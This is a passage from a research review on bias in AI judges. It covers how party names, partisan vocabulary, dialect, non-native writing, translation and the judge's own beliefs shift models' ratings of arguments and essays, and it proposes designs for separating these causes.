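Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, asked models to vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish real parliamentary motions. Each model voted on each motion once with no party named and once with the motion attributed to each party in the relevant parliament. The researchers then calculated an index of how much each party's name changed the model's support. If a model backed 600 of 1,000 motions without a name and 550 when they were attributed to the Spanish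 party Vox, its index for Vox would be −5%.

Naming a right-wing party, such as Vox, the Dutch Party for Freedom or the Norwegian Progress Party, reduced the models' support the most in all three countries. The effect was especially strong in GPT-4o mini. When no party was named, the models voted most like left-wing parties, so the penalty fell mainly on parties whose views were far from the models' own. This is consistent with the idea that a party can be an outgroup because it opposes views a model has learned.

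Among the exceptions, Llama 2 7B became more supportive of motions under almost any party's name, while Mistral 7B became less supportive under nearly all the Norwegian parties' names and hardly changed under the Dutch or Spanish ones. Most of the models were small, and all dated from 2024 or earlier. The objection about meaning applies here too. Chen and colleagues removed the preambles and reasons from the motions to avoid persuasive language, so a party name may have helped a model guess what a proposal was for.

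### The same argument under different letterheads

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) summarises Loi's preregistered experiment, which tested argument strength directly and on much newer models. The experiment used two opposed arguments on each of three topics: American AI policy, Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing, and Swiss nuclear energy. Each argument appeared under the names of different political organisations, usually ones with opposing views. Five chat models and one specialised evaluator produced 2,976 usable ratings, each in a separate request.

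The clearest result came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which rated the two arguments on AI policy as follows on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Argument | Under CODEPINK | Under College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

Sol scored the national-security argument 0.28 lower under the name of CODEPINK, a left-wing anti-war group, than under College Republicans. It scored the civil-rights argument 0.02 higher under CODEPINK. A uniform penalty for CODEPINK would have lowered both scores by a similar amount. The difference between the two gaps, 0.30, is an interaction, which measures how much the effect of the name depends on the text.

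The result for Sol fits Germani and Spitale's mismatch explanation of the nationality penalty, and Loi's opposed texts are a more direct test of that explanation than Germani and Spitale's own statements could be. Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also each showed interactions larger than 0.05 in at least one German and one Swiss comparison. The older GPT-4o stayed below 0.05 on every pair, so newer models are not obviously less sensitive to party.

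Mismatch can't be the whole explanation. Loi placed the AfD, a far-right German party, and the Young Liberals on the same side of the borrowing debate, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated them differently depending on the text. The experiment also had no versions without a name, so it cannot show whether the CODEPINK name lowered scores or the College Republicans name raised them.

Loi argues that a surprising source can be a good reason to take an argument more seriously, because people usually lose something by speaking against their own side. In an earlier exploratory audit, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes reasoned this way. It raised its rating of an argument for reforming the borrowing limit from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument was attributed to Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative, and wrote that his change of position made the case more credible. But it lowered its rating of an argument for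 keeping the limit from 0.65 to 0.60 when the argument was attributed to Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, and wrote that the argument seemed inconsistent with her party's stance. The audit presented the names one after another in the same conversation, so earlier ratings may have affected later ones. Still, a judge that treated surprising sources consistently would not raise one rating and lower the other without explaining the difference.

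### Scoring presidential debates

Ordinary political speech is harder to interpret because the two parties do not say the same things. In *Exploring the Jungle of Bias*, Jenny, Billeter and colleagues (2023) sampled 150 excerpts of about 1,900 words each from American presidential and vice-presidential debates going back to 1960. They had GPT-3.5 rate the speakers from 0 to 1 on about a hundred attributes, including how well they argued, how clear they were and how respectfully they behaved.

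Democrats scored higher on average, with a correlation of 0.43 between being a Democrat and the overall score. The correlation varied widely with the question's wording. It was 0.47 when the question was about the quality of the speaker's arguments, 0.35 when it was about whether the arguments improved the speaker's chance of winning the election, and 0.17 when it was about whether they improved the debate.

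This gap doesn't prove that the model favoured Democrats for being Democrats. If the Democrats in the sample spoke more clearly or interrupted less, a judge that ignored party would still give them higher scores. A partial correlation can allow for this by estimating how strongly two things are related when a third is held constant. Suppose clarity has a correlation of 0.6 with both being a Democrat and the score. The partial correlation between party and score is then (0.43 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²), or about 0.11, so clarity would account for most of the gap.

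Jenny and colleagues used such adjustments to map which attributes influenced the others. None of the strongest links ran directly from party to score. They conclude that the raw correlation probably exaggerates direct party bias, and that part of the gap may exist because the model considered formal qualities such as objectivity and coherence but gave too little weight to emotional appeal.

The map does not rule out bias in the model, however. GPT-3.5 also rated clarity and respect, and the transcripts identified the speakers. If it rated Democrats as clearer because of their party, that bias would affect the score through the clarity rating, and the adjustment would treat it as a legitimate difference. Matched pairs with the speakers' names and parties swapped could show whether this happened.

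### Models without a party

In experiments on motivated reasoning, the tendency to reason towards a conclusion one already wants, people rate arguments as stronger when their party takes the same position. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, tested whether language models do the same when nobody has assigned them a party. They repeated four American experiments from 2013 to 2016 on ten models. The experiments covered subjects such as oil drilling, fracking, tax cuts and legal status for young immigrants. Depending on the condition, the prompt described which party backed a policy or how divided the parties were, or told the model to expect to justify an opinion or a party affiliation.

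The models did not reproduce the human pattern. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by average support, separately for people and for each model. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. GPT-4o mini had the highest value, 0.53 on an energy law, but scored −0.26 on oil drilling and immigration. The models' ratings of argument strength agreed moderately with people's in one experiment and hardly at all in another. Where people's results differed by party, the researchers compared the models with Democrats, because most models lean left.

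These results count against the idea that a model comes with a party loyalty like a voter's. Party names could still have an effect, since a model could support bills less whenever Republicans backed them and still order the conditions differently from people. Some of the prompts were also weak tests, because a model without a party has no affiliation to justify. Many models often declined to answer, so only three of the ten gave enough opinions to be compared on all four experiments, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave too few for any of them.

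The results differ when models are assigned a political side. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), models playing left-wing and right-wing Spaniards read identical posts under different leaders' names, and each side judged the posts most harshly when they carried the name of a leader from the other side.

### Changing the words and keeping the position

A writer can reveal a political side without naming a party. In American arguments about immigration, "undocumented immigrant" suggests one side and "illegal immigrant" the other. Such terms can affect human readers. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) cites research by Djourelova (2023), which found that after the Associated Press news agency stopped using "illegal immigrant", people whose local media relied on its reports became less supportive of restrictive immigration policies. This finding is about policy opinions, not how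 readers judge an argument.

No published experiment seems to have tested AI judges by keeping a position fixed and changing only the partisan terms. The nearest evidence concerns whether models associate features of a text with a political side. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on news articles that experts had labelled left, centre or right. Fine-tuning made the model more accurate, but also made its labels depend on how favourably an article treated certain topics. Favourable coverage of social issues such as immigration and abortion moved its label slightly to the left. The experts' labels showed no significant dependence of this kind. Chatterjee used existing articles, which differ in many ways besides tone, and had the model identify their politics rather than judge their quality.

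A suitable experiment would cross position with vocabulary, much as Loi crossed text with source. Take two arguments about whether a state should issue driving licences to immigrants without legal status. One is in favour and cites a fall in hit-and-run accidents; the other is against and cites a rise in licence fraud. Each comes in two versions that differ only in the term for the immigrants. A judge might give these invented scores out of ten:

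| Position | "Undocumented" | "Illegal" |
|---|---|---|
| For licences | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Against licences | 6.2 | 5.8 |

In real debates, speakers usually use their own side's vocabulary. A study of real texts would therefore mostly compare the top left score with the bottom right one and find a gap of 1.8 points, with no way to tell what caused it.

All four scores together make it possible to separate the causes. Switching from "undocumented" to "illegal" lowers the score by 1.2 points in the argument for licences and by 0.4 in the argument against. Suppose the judge deducts *v* points for the word "illegal" wherever it appears, and *m* points whenever the vocabulary doesn't match the position. In the argument for licences, the switch adds both penalties, so *v* + *m* = 1.2. In the argument against, it adds the penalty for the word but removes the mismatch penalty, so *v* − *m* = 0.4. The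 judge therefore deducts 0.8 points for the word and 0.4 for a mismatch.

Vocabulary accounts for 0.8 points of the 1.8-point gap. The other 1.0 is a difference between the two positions. The argument against licences may be weaker, or the judge may disagree with its conclusion, and this design can't distinguish between these explanations.

If the scores differed between rows but not between columns, the vocabulary would have no effect. If "illegal" lowered the score for one position and raised it equally for the other, the judge would be reacting only to mismatches between vocabulary and position, and the two changes would cancel out in an average over both positions.

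"Illegal" differs in meaning from "undocumented" because it draws attention to a breach of the law, so a judge instructed to reward neutral language might have a legitimate reason to mark it down. Adding a third version using a plainer phrase such as "immigrants without legal status" would show whether "illegal" loses points or "undocumented" gains them. The experiment should also include loaded terms from the left. If a judge is only enforcing neutral language, it should penalise "anti-choice" as readily as "pro-abortion".

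Detecting penalties of this size would also take many repeats. If each of the four versions received *n* independent scores as noisy as those in Yagubyan's experiment, the margin of error on either penalty would be about 1.2/√*n* points. Reducing it to 0.2 points would take 36 scores per version. The experiment would still need many different arguments to support a conclusion about partisan vocabulary in general.

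## Dialect, slang and informal writing

A writer who knows that "illegal immigrant" can suggest a political affiliation can pick another term. Grammar, spelling and everyday vocabulary are harder to change because they depend on where people grew up, which language they learned first and how much formal writing they have done. These features can reveal a writer's background even when the judge sees no name, group label or party.

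### African American English

AAE has its own grammar, and some of its rules look like mistakes to a reader who knows only standard American English. An unchanging "be" marks a habitual action, so "he be working" means he works regularly, whether or not he is at work now. Speakers can also leave out "is" and "are", as in "she fun". In one pair of matching sentences, the AAE version begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the standard version begins "I am so happy".

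These rules can affect the content of an argument. "Drivers be speeding on Mill Street" means that drivers regularly speed there, which is a better reason to close the street than a few drivers speeding today. A judge that mistook "be" for a grammatical error would miss part of the evidence.

The sentence about dreams comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), which adapted the Montreal experiment with bilingual speakers to language models. The researchers took 2,019 tweets in AAE with translations into standard English and put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says [the tweet] tends to be". They then measured how much probability the model gave to continuations such as "intelligent" or "lazy". No prompt mentioned race. They applied this method, called matched guise probing, to 12 models,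 the newest of which was GPT-4. They also ran it on unpaired tweets with different meanings. The two sets gave similar results, and the main figures combine them.

The models linked African American English (AAE) to strongly negative traits. For three of the older model families, the top five adjectives included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These were also among the five adjectives that Americans most often chose for African Americans in studies from 1933 and 1951. The models matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of AAE speakers and 62.1% of standard English speakers. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty over life in prison for 27.7% of AAE speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers.

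These tasks show that dialect alone can shift a model's decision, although they are far from judging an argument, since a tweet about bad dreams contains no evidence for any verdict. A test with race labels can miss the problem, because GPT-4 produced only positive traits when Hofmann and colleagues asked it openly about African Americans.

Newer models still have these associations. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had LLaMA 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate dialect and standard English versions of the same tweets on 12 traits, using a scale from 1 to 5. All three models rated the standard English versions more favourably. When the models rated one tweet at a time, most of the differences were small to moderate. The difference in ratings for articulateness was among the largest, at 0.59 to 0.69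 standard deviations.

The gaps mostly grew when the models saw both versions side by side. DeepSeek's gaps increased by about 52% on average, although some other versions of LLaMA showed no consistent increase. This is a concern for pairwise judging, but the experiment may exaggerate it because dialect is hard to overlook when it is the only difference between two versions of a tweet. Competing arguments usually differ in many other ways.

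Naming the dialect in the prompt didn't remove the bias. It widened the gaps for DeepSeek and the GPT model when the tweets were compared side by side, and narrowed them for DeepSeek and LLaMA when the tweets appeared alone.

### The same answer in three styles

Grading is closer to the task of judging an argument. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer three times, once with grammar errors, once in casual language and once with phrasing typical of non-native speakers, while keeping the content correct. A casual maths answer might include "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". LLaMA 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both released in 2024, marked all the originals and rewrites from 1 to 10.

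The essays lost the following number of points on average:

| Rewrite | LLaMA 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, most penalties were close to zero. The only significant one was Qwen's deduction of 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics. Jadhav and colleagues attribute the difference from essays to subjectivity, because a model can check that *x* = 4 however the student phrases it but has no such check for an essay.

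The grading prompt told both models to ignore grammar, spelling, writing style and non-standard English, but the essay penalties appeared anyway. The instruction may still have reduced them. Every grader received it, so there is no comparison to show whether it did.

The deductions were also very uniform. Because the models gave whole-number marks, LLaMA's average penalty for informal essays and the reported effect size of 4.25 standard deviations together imply that at least 16 of the 20 essays lost exactly two points. The same reasoning implies that Qwen took exactly one point off 18 of the 20 essays with non-native phrasing. If the models had struggled to understand the rewrites, the deductions would probably have varied more, because the models would have understood some essays better than others. A near-constant deduction looks more like a fixed penalty for style, though it might also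 reflect coarse marking, if a model gives almost every competent essay an 8 and almost every casual one a 6.

Some of the penalty for casually written essays could be deserved. A casual rewrite can keep every claim but word it less precisely, and precise wording matters more in an essay than in a solved equation.

### Native and non-native writing

*Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) used real non-native writing instead of imitations. Learners of Japanese had written emails asking for a recommendation letter, asking for more time or declining a request, and native speakers had rewritten each email with the same content. The raters were 1,536 Japanese people, who each read one email, and six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They were told nothing about the writer, whom they rated from 1 to 5 on fluency, status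 (how intelligent, competent and educated the writer seemed) and solidarity (how approachable, trustworthy and considerate).

People and every model rated the learners' emails lower on all three measures. People's ratings were 1.11 points lower for fluency, 0.57 for status and 0.49 for solidarity. GPT-5.4's were 0.95 lower for fluency and 0.62 for status, but only about 0.2 for solidarity.

The fluency gap is expected, since the learners were less fluent. The status gap is more troubling, because an awkward sentence in a second language is poor evidence of low intelligence. The models gave lower competence ratings but rarely mentioned competence in their written comments, so reading the comments would not have revealed the problem, as in Marioriyad and colleagues' study.

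The human ratings did not vary significantly with the learner's first language, but all six models' ratings did on at least two of the three measures. Orita and colleagues suggest that people reacted to the writer as a foreigner, whereas the models reacted to finer differences in the text. If so, a penalty that looks like bias against a nationality may come partly from the kinds of errors that speakers of its language tend to make.

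In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026), a version of Google's Gemma 3 27B trained to mark essays scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Human examiners had sorted the essays into low, medium and high bands. Within each band, the model gave higher scores to essays by speakers of European languages than to those by speakers of East Asian languages.

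This is weaker evidence of unfairness than it appears. The medium band covers human scores from 2.5 to 3.5, and the public data don't include the exact scores. Examiners placed 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band, compared with 17% of the Japanese speakers'. The German speakers' essays in the medium band were therefore probably closer to the top of it, and the model may have been right to score them higher. TOEFL also tests English, so graders should deduct marks for language errors even when they don't weaken the argument.

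### Does the judge have to recognise the writer's background?

If bias depends on group identity, it should be larger when the judge can tell which group the writer belongs to. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, tested this with about 5,600 argumentative essays by American school students. They asked GPT-4o to infer from each essay whether the writer was a native English speaker. In a separate session, GPT-4o marked the essays from 1 to 6, and the researchers compared its marks with those of trained human raters.

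When GPT-4o had correctly identified the writer's language background, its average marking error was 0.21 points larger for non-native speakers than for native speakers. When it had not, its average error was 0.04 points smaller for non-native speakers. The model usually declined to guess the writer's gender, and its marks showed little sign of gender bias.

The results don't show that recognising a non-native writer made the model unfair. The essays it recognised as non-native probably had more unusual phrasing, which could have disrupted the marking even if the model inferred nothing about the writer. The measure also records only the size of the errors, not their direction, so it doesn't show that these students got lower marks than they deserved.

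GPT-4o also wasn't especially good at telling whether the students were native speakers. It gave a definite answer for nearly every essay and was right about 82% of the time. About 90% of the students were native speakers, so always answering "native" would have been more accurate.

### Translation does not always lower the score

Translating a text is another way to vary its form. It can test a simpler idea, that AI judges give lower marks to text that is less familiar to them. Translation differs from a change of dialect, though, partly because standard Hindi doesn't carry the stigma that AAE carries in the United States.

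The evidence is mostly against the idea that AI judges discount outgroup language. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four prompted judges and four reward models the same questions and answers, professionally translated into 23 languages. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores. Hindi and Hebrew were near the top and English, French and Italian near the bottom, with a gap of about half a point on the judges' five-point scale. GPT-4.1 mini showed a similar gap, and Qwen3 32B showed one of 1.28 points in one test.

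A pairwise test would miss this shift because two answers in Hindi gain about the same amount, so the judge still picks the better one. The shift matters when answers in every language have to meet the same minimum score. For example, one reward model scored a poor English answer to a loaded question about free speech at −4.51, low enough to filter it out. The Ukrainian version scored 3.57 and passed.

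The evaluators gave higher scores to texts they were less certain about, perhaps because they hold unfamiliar languages to a lower standard. However, uncertainty did not explain the whole difference in scores between languages.

Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, found that judges' verdicts varied with the language of the answers but did not favor English. Four judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared 419 pairs of answers in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two. Switching from English to either other version changed 10.7% to 14.4% of verdicts and made all four judges less accurate. When the judges compared an English answer with its Chinese translation, they called a tie 82% to 98% of the time. When they did choose one, every judge chose Chinese more often than English.

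*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which paired right answers with wrong ones, came to a different conclusion. The study gave judges one answer in English and one in another language, and measured how much more accurate they were when the right answer was in English. A judge that was right 90% of the time when the right answer was in English and 80% when it was in Swahili would have a ten-point preference for English. Most judges preferred English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, one judge almost always preferred English and another almost always preferred the other language.

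These results differ partly because the judges were given different tasks. Yin's judges could call a tie between equivalent answers, whereas the judges in *Fairness or Fluency?* had to choose between a right answer and a wrong one, and may have judged by language when they didn't know which was right. The higher scores for Hindi and Hebrew came from marking each answer separately, without an English answer for comparison. The evidence is also limited. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) identified 650 papers that mention AI judges, of which only 33 used them in multilingual or low-resource settings, often with a single judge model.

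### Misreading, informality or stereotype

A judge might mark down an argument written in dialect because it misreads the text. It might understand the text but treat informality as a sign of poor work. Or it might associate the dialect with a group and apply a stereotype of that group.

Misreading is a real possibility, because models reason less accurately about questions in AAE. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, converted multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles from standard English into AAE and gave both versions to seven models. GPT-4's accuracy changed as follows:

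| Subject | Standard English | AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Social science | 85.3% | 71.1% |
| Humanities | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| Science and mathematics | 82.1% | 74.5% |
| Logic puzzles | 63.8% | 62.0% |

These questions have right answers, so the drop in accuracy can't be a matter of taste. A model that misunderstands a question about economics could also misunderstand an argument about it. Some of the drop may come from using a language model to convert the questions to African American English (AAE), although AAE speakers rated a sample of its output as realistic.

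A judge that copes with a few inserted AAE features may still struggle more with AAE as people actually write it. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) cites a comparison in which questions that people rewrote in AAE reduced accuracy considerably more than questions with AAE features inserted by rule.

But misreading can't explain everything. Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models were better at predicting AAE text yet had stronger negative associations with its speakers. If the associations came from poor comprehension, they should have weakened as comprehension improved.

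The essay penalties are consistent with judges treating informality as a sign of poor work. Judges deducted more for casual language than for grammar errors, and the deductions hardly varied from essay to essay. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that models learned this from training text in which casual writing often appears in low-quality material. Such a judge would mark down anyone who writes casually, but the penalty would mostly affect groups whose everyday English is furthest from formal prose.

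A general dislike of non-standard writing doesn't fully explain the reaction to African American English (AAE). Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and neither accounted for the stereotypes that AAE produced.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found further evidence of stereotypes specific to each group. They presented ten models with 260 statements in standard American English, AAE, Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English, the formal variety used in Nigerian institutions. They measured which adjectives the models linked to the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. For a neighbour, AAE most increased the association with "shady", and Nigerian Pidgin with "foreign". For a tenant, Pidgin most increased the association with "corrupt" and "lazy". A uniform penalty for non-standard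 English would not produce different traits for each dialect.

The average effects were small, only modestly larger than those of swapping trivial details such as whether the person liked red or blue. Some of the changes also did not fit a stereotype. Nigerian Pidgin, for example, made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely for a roommate, although a stereotype should raise one and lower the other. That looks more like poor handling of unfamiliar text than stereotyping.

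Abdullah and Orji also report a correlation of 0.92 between how unpredictable a dialect was to the models and how strongly they linked it to negative adjectives. The correlation rests on four averages, one for each variety of English, so it is weak evidence that unfamiliarity causes the bias. With four points, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 8% of the time. The high scores for Hindi and Hebrew also count against a general rule that unfamiliar text gets worse marks.

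Each explanation makes different predictions about an argument in AAE:

| Test | Misreading | Informality | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the judge an accurate standard English paraphrase beside the original | Penalty disappears | Penalty remains | Penalty remains |
| Compare AAE with equally clear, equally informal writing that signals no group | No difference | No difference | AAE scores lower |
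| Ask about a trait that the stereotype favours, such as musical talent | No advantage for AAE | No advantage for AAE | AAE scores higher |

The last test is possible because Hofmann and colleagues found that models associated AAE speakers with work as singers, musicians and comedians. Misreading the text or applying a general penalty for its style would not explain why a model favours the speaker for those jobs.

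More than one explanation may apply to the same judge. Suppose an argument loses 1.5 points when it appears in AAE, and placing a paraphrase beside the original recovers 0.5. If equally clear informal writing with no link to a group loses 0.6 points, stereotype could account for the remaining 0.4. This split assumes that the effects add together. The hardest part would be finding informal writing that signals no group.

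The right remedy depends on the cause. Training on more AAE could reduce misreading, but better comprehension won't help if the judge interprets the argument correctly and is biased against the speaker. Rewriting the argument in standard English before marking it could hide the dialect, but a rewriter that misreads "be" would pass that error on to the judge.

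## When the judge disagrees with the conclusion

Arguments that use a group's vocabulary often express its opinions too, so a judge that gives low marks to arguments containing "illegal immigrant" may be reacting to the policy they support rather than to the people who wrote them.

Suppose a judge takes two points off every argument against a carbon tax, regardless of who wrote it. If 80% of rural writers and 30% of urban writers oppose the tax, rural writers lose 1.6 points on average and urban writers lose 0.6. The one-point gap between the groups comes from the penalty on the conclusion, not from any penalty for being rural.

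This account could explain much of the gap between Democrats and Republicans in Jenny and colleagues' debate transcripts, where the parties argued for different positions. It can't explain DeepSeek's reaction to Chinese authors, because DeepSeek mostly agreed with the same Taiwan statements when they had no label. Varying position and vocabulary independently, as in the driving-licence example, would show how much each contributes. Researchers have also tested directly whether AI judges mark arguments by their conclusions at all.

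### One added word

Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, collected 1,263 claims, of which 473 were matters of opinion, 442 were misinformation and 348 were harmful, such as stereotypes about groups. They built 27,756 arguments for and against these claims, from one-sentence assertions to developed cases, and had 15 models rate how persuasive each argument was from 1 to 7. All 15 gave higher ratings to arguments for claims they accepted.

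In one example, the sentence "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" scored 1. Changing "can" to "cannot" raised the score to 6, and the model praised the new sentence for its "reliance on evidence and scientific consensus". Neither sentence contains any evidence, and human raters gave both a 1.

The average gaps are smaller than the five points in this example. For harmful claims under the first of four prompts, the negated version beat the original by 0.78 points with Qwen3 4B, 1.57 with GPT-4o mini and 2.51 with DeepSeek V3.2. The largest average gap, from Tulu 3, an open model, on misinformation, was 3.4 points, more than half the scale's range. Some bare assertions that the models accepted scored 6 or 7, while well-crafted arguments for the other side scored 1 or 2.

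None of the four prompts, including one that told the judge to rate the rhetoric whether or not it agreed, removed the gap for harmful claims or misinformation. With an early version of Tulu 3, for example, the gap on harmful claims was between 1.76 and 1.99 points under every prompt. Zahraei and colleagues also report that instructions to set agreement aside made the bias worse in 35% to 43% of conditions. If the instructions had no effect, the gap would still be slightly larger in about half of the conditions by chance, so these figures suggest that the instructions did little or helped slightly.

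Zahraei and colleagues examined the reasoning of eight models in cases where a bare assertion had scored 5 or more. In 88% of these cases, the model wrote that the argument lacked evidence but gave it a high score anyway. One model gave a 6 to the claim that you cannot tell people's sexual orientation from how they look or act, because it was a "generally accepted truth". In another 11%, the model credited the sentence with the support of unnamed experts or a scientific consensus, and in 1% it cited specific studies or institutions that the sentence never mentioned. By contrast, the judges tested by Marioriyad and colleagues rarely mentioned the author labels that changed their verdicts. A judge's explanations may therefore reveal a preference for accepted claims more reliably than a preference for certain authors.

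People are not a neutral standard either, at least on disputed political questions. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments by Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann. Participants could tell good arguments from bad ones, but agreement with the claim affected their ratings about three times as much as quality did. One experiment included pairs of muddled arguments that used nearly the same sentences in a different order but had opposite conclusions. Left- and right-leaning participants each preferred the version whose conclusion matched their politics.

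Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, propose that this human tendency arises because people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs and look harder for ways to refute them, so they find more faults. The AI judges' explanations instead show leniency towards empty claims that the judge accepts. Either extra scrutiny for one side or leniency towards the other can produce the same gap in scores.

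### Essays, debates and documents

"Persuasive" is ambiguous, and a judge might take it to mean "likely to be believed", in which case a widely accepted sentence deserves a good score. Zahraei and colleagues therefore tested seven models on three other tasks, using 100 misinformation claims and 100 harmful stereotypes.

In the first task, the models rated the quality of well-written essays that had the same structure but different conclusions. In the second, they scored two debaters who argued opposite sides in speeches with the same structure, and the researchers swapped the order of the speakers to check for order effects. In the third, the models checked a claim against an authoritative document that supported it, and the researchers recorded how often a model overrode the document because the claim contradicted what the model had learned in training.

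| Judge | Essay points lost for a harmful conclusion | Debate points gained by the true side | Documents overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.40 | 2.22 | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.76 | 2.05 | 39% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.76 | 0.36 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.62 | 89% |

The essay and debate figures cover the stereotypes, and the document figures cover misinformation. Llama hardly penalised essays for their conclusions but almost always overrode the documents, so a judge that does well on one task may do badly on another.

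Asking for explicit reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias, and increased it in 40% of conditions. In debates about stereotypes, it raised OLMo's preference for the true side from 0.36 to 2.86 points. OLMo's reasoning cited the facts instead of the speeches.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an AI judge compared arguments written by four models. It tended to rate an argument as clearer, more relevant and better supported when the model that wrote it was arguing against its own beliefs. This doesn't contradict the results above, because the judge may not have shared those beliefs. But language models often have similar opinions, and if this judge's opinions were close to the debaters', it often preferred the side it disagreed with.

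### When a judge should care about the truth

One defence of these judges is that false claims should get lower scores, and for many tasks this is right. A moderator on a health forum should treat the two sentences about bleach very differently, and a judge choosing which answer to show a user should prefer the true one. A judge asked whether an argument is sound should also mark it down for false premises, because a sound argument needs true premises as well as valid reasoning.

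A false conclusion is also a good reason to search the argument for a mistake. A tidy proof that 1 equals 2, for example, must contain one somewhere. But a judge asked to rate the reasoning has to find the mistake before taking off marks, because otherwise it is grading the conclusion.

The defence does not apply when the task is to decide whether a conclusion follows from its premises. For example, "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid although its conclusion is true, because the premises could still be true if roses were trees. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), 14 models judged short arguments like this one. On average, they were 10.8 percentage points more accurate when logic and intuition gave the same answer than when they conflicted. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell from 82.0%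 to 35.2%. The fall was only 1.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a model can judge whether a conclusion follows without relying on whether it seems true.

The defence also doesn't apply when the judge must mark answers against a key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then replaced the reference with a different answer, as might happen when a fact changes after a model's training. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The judges often rejected candidates that plainly matched the new reference. The fall almost disappeared when the new reference agreed with what a judge already believed, so the main problem was the conflict with the judge's beliefs,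 not difficulty in following instructions.

GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. That is encouraging, because most of the models in Zahraei and colleagues' study were small, and newer judges might also be better at separating truth from rhetoric. But matching an answer to a key is much more clear-cut than rating an essay, so doing it well doesn't establish that a judge can rate essays well.

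The document test falls somewhere in between. If a document says that bleach cures COVID-19, a judge should reject it when asked whether the claim is true, but should say that the document supports the claim when asked only that.

### An invented man

The defence also assumes that the judges' beliefs are true. Their beliefs about most of the misinformation are true, which makes it hard to tell whether a score follows the facts or just what the model learned. Zahraei and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a man, Dr. Soriel Anvik, so there were no facts for a score to follow.

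The researchers had OLMo 3 7B rate arguments about Anvik before it had learned anything about him. They then trained one copy of the model on 1,002 documents praising him and another on 836 documents criticising him, and had each copy rate the arguments again.

Praise raised the score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" from 1 to 6 and lowered the score for a strong argument against him from 7 to 1. Criticism raised the score for "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" from 1 to 7 and lowered the score for "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" from 7 to 1.

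These are extreme cases, and the average changes, each based on one or two of the four prompts, were much smaller. After the praise, positive assertions gained about 1.2 points and stronger negative arguments lost 1.0 to 1.1. After the criticism, negative assertions gained 1.3 points and positive ones lost 1.7. The extreme cases also show that the untrained model's ratings were erratic, since it gave "smart" a 1 and "compassionate" a 7, although both are one-sentence compliments to a stranger.

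Training can also change a model's answers in ways unrelated to the beliefs in the documents. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), even neutral training moved three models' choices towards the positive belief "worthy", by 14 to 24 percentage points. A general drift towards positive answers might therefore explain part of the effect of the praise, but not the result of the criticism experiment, where the scores moved the other way. The sizes of the two effects are harder to compare, because the researchers trained the second copy by a different method and for many more passes through the documents.

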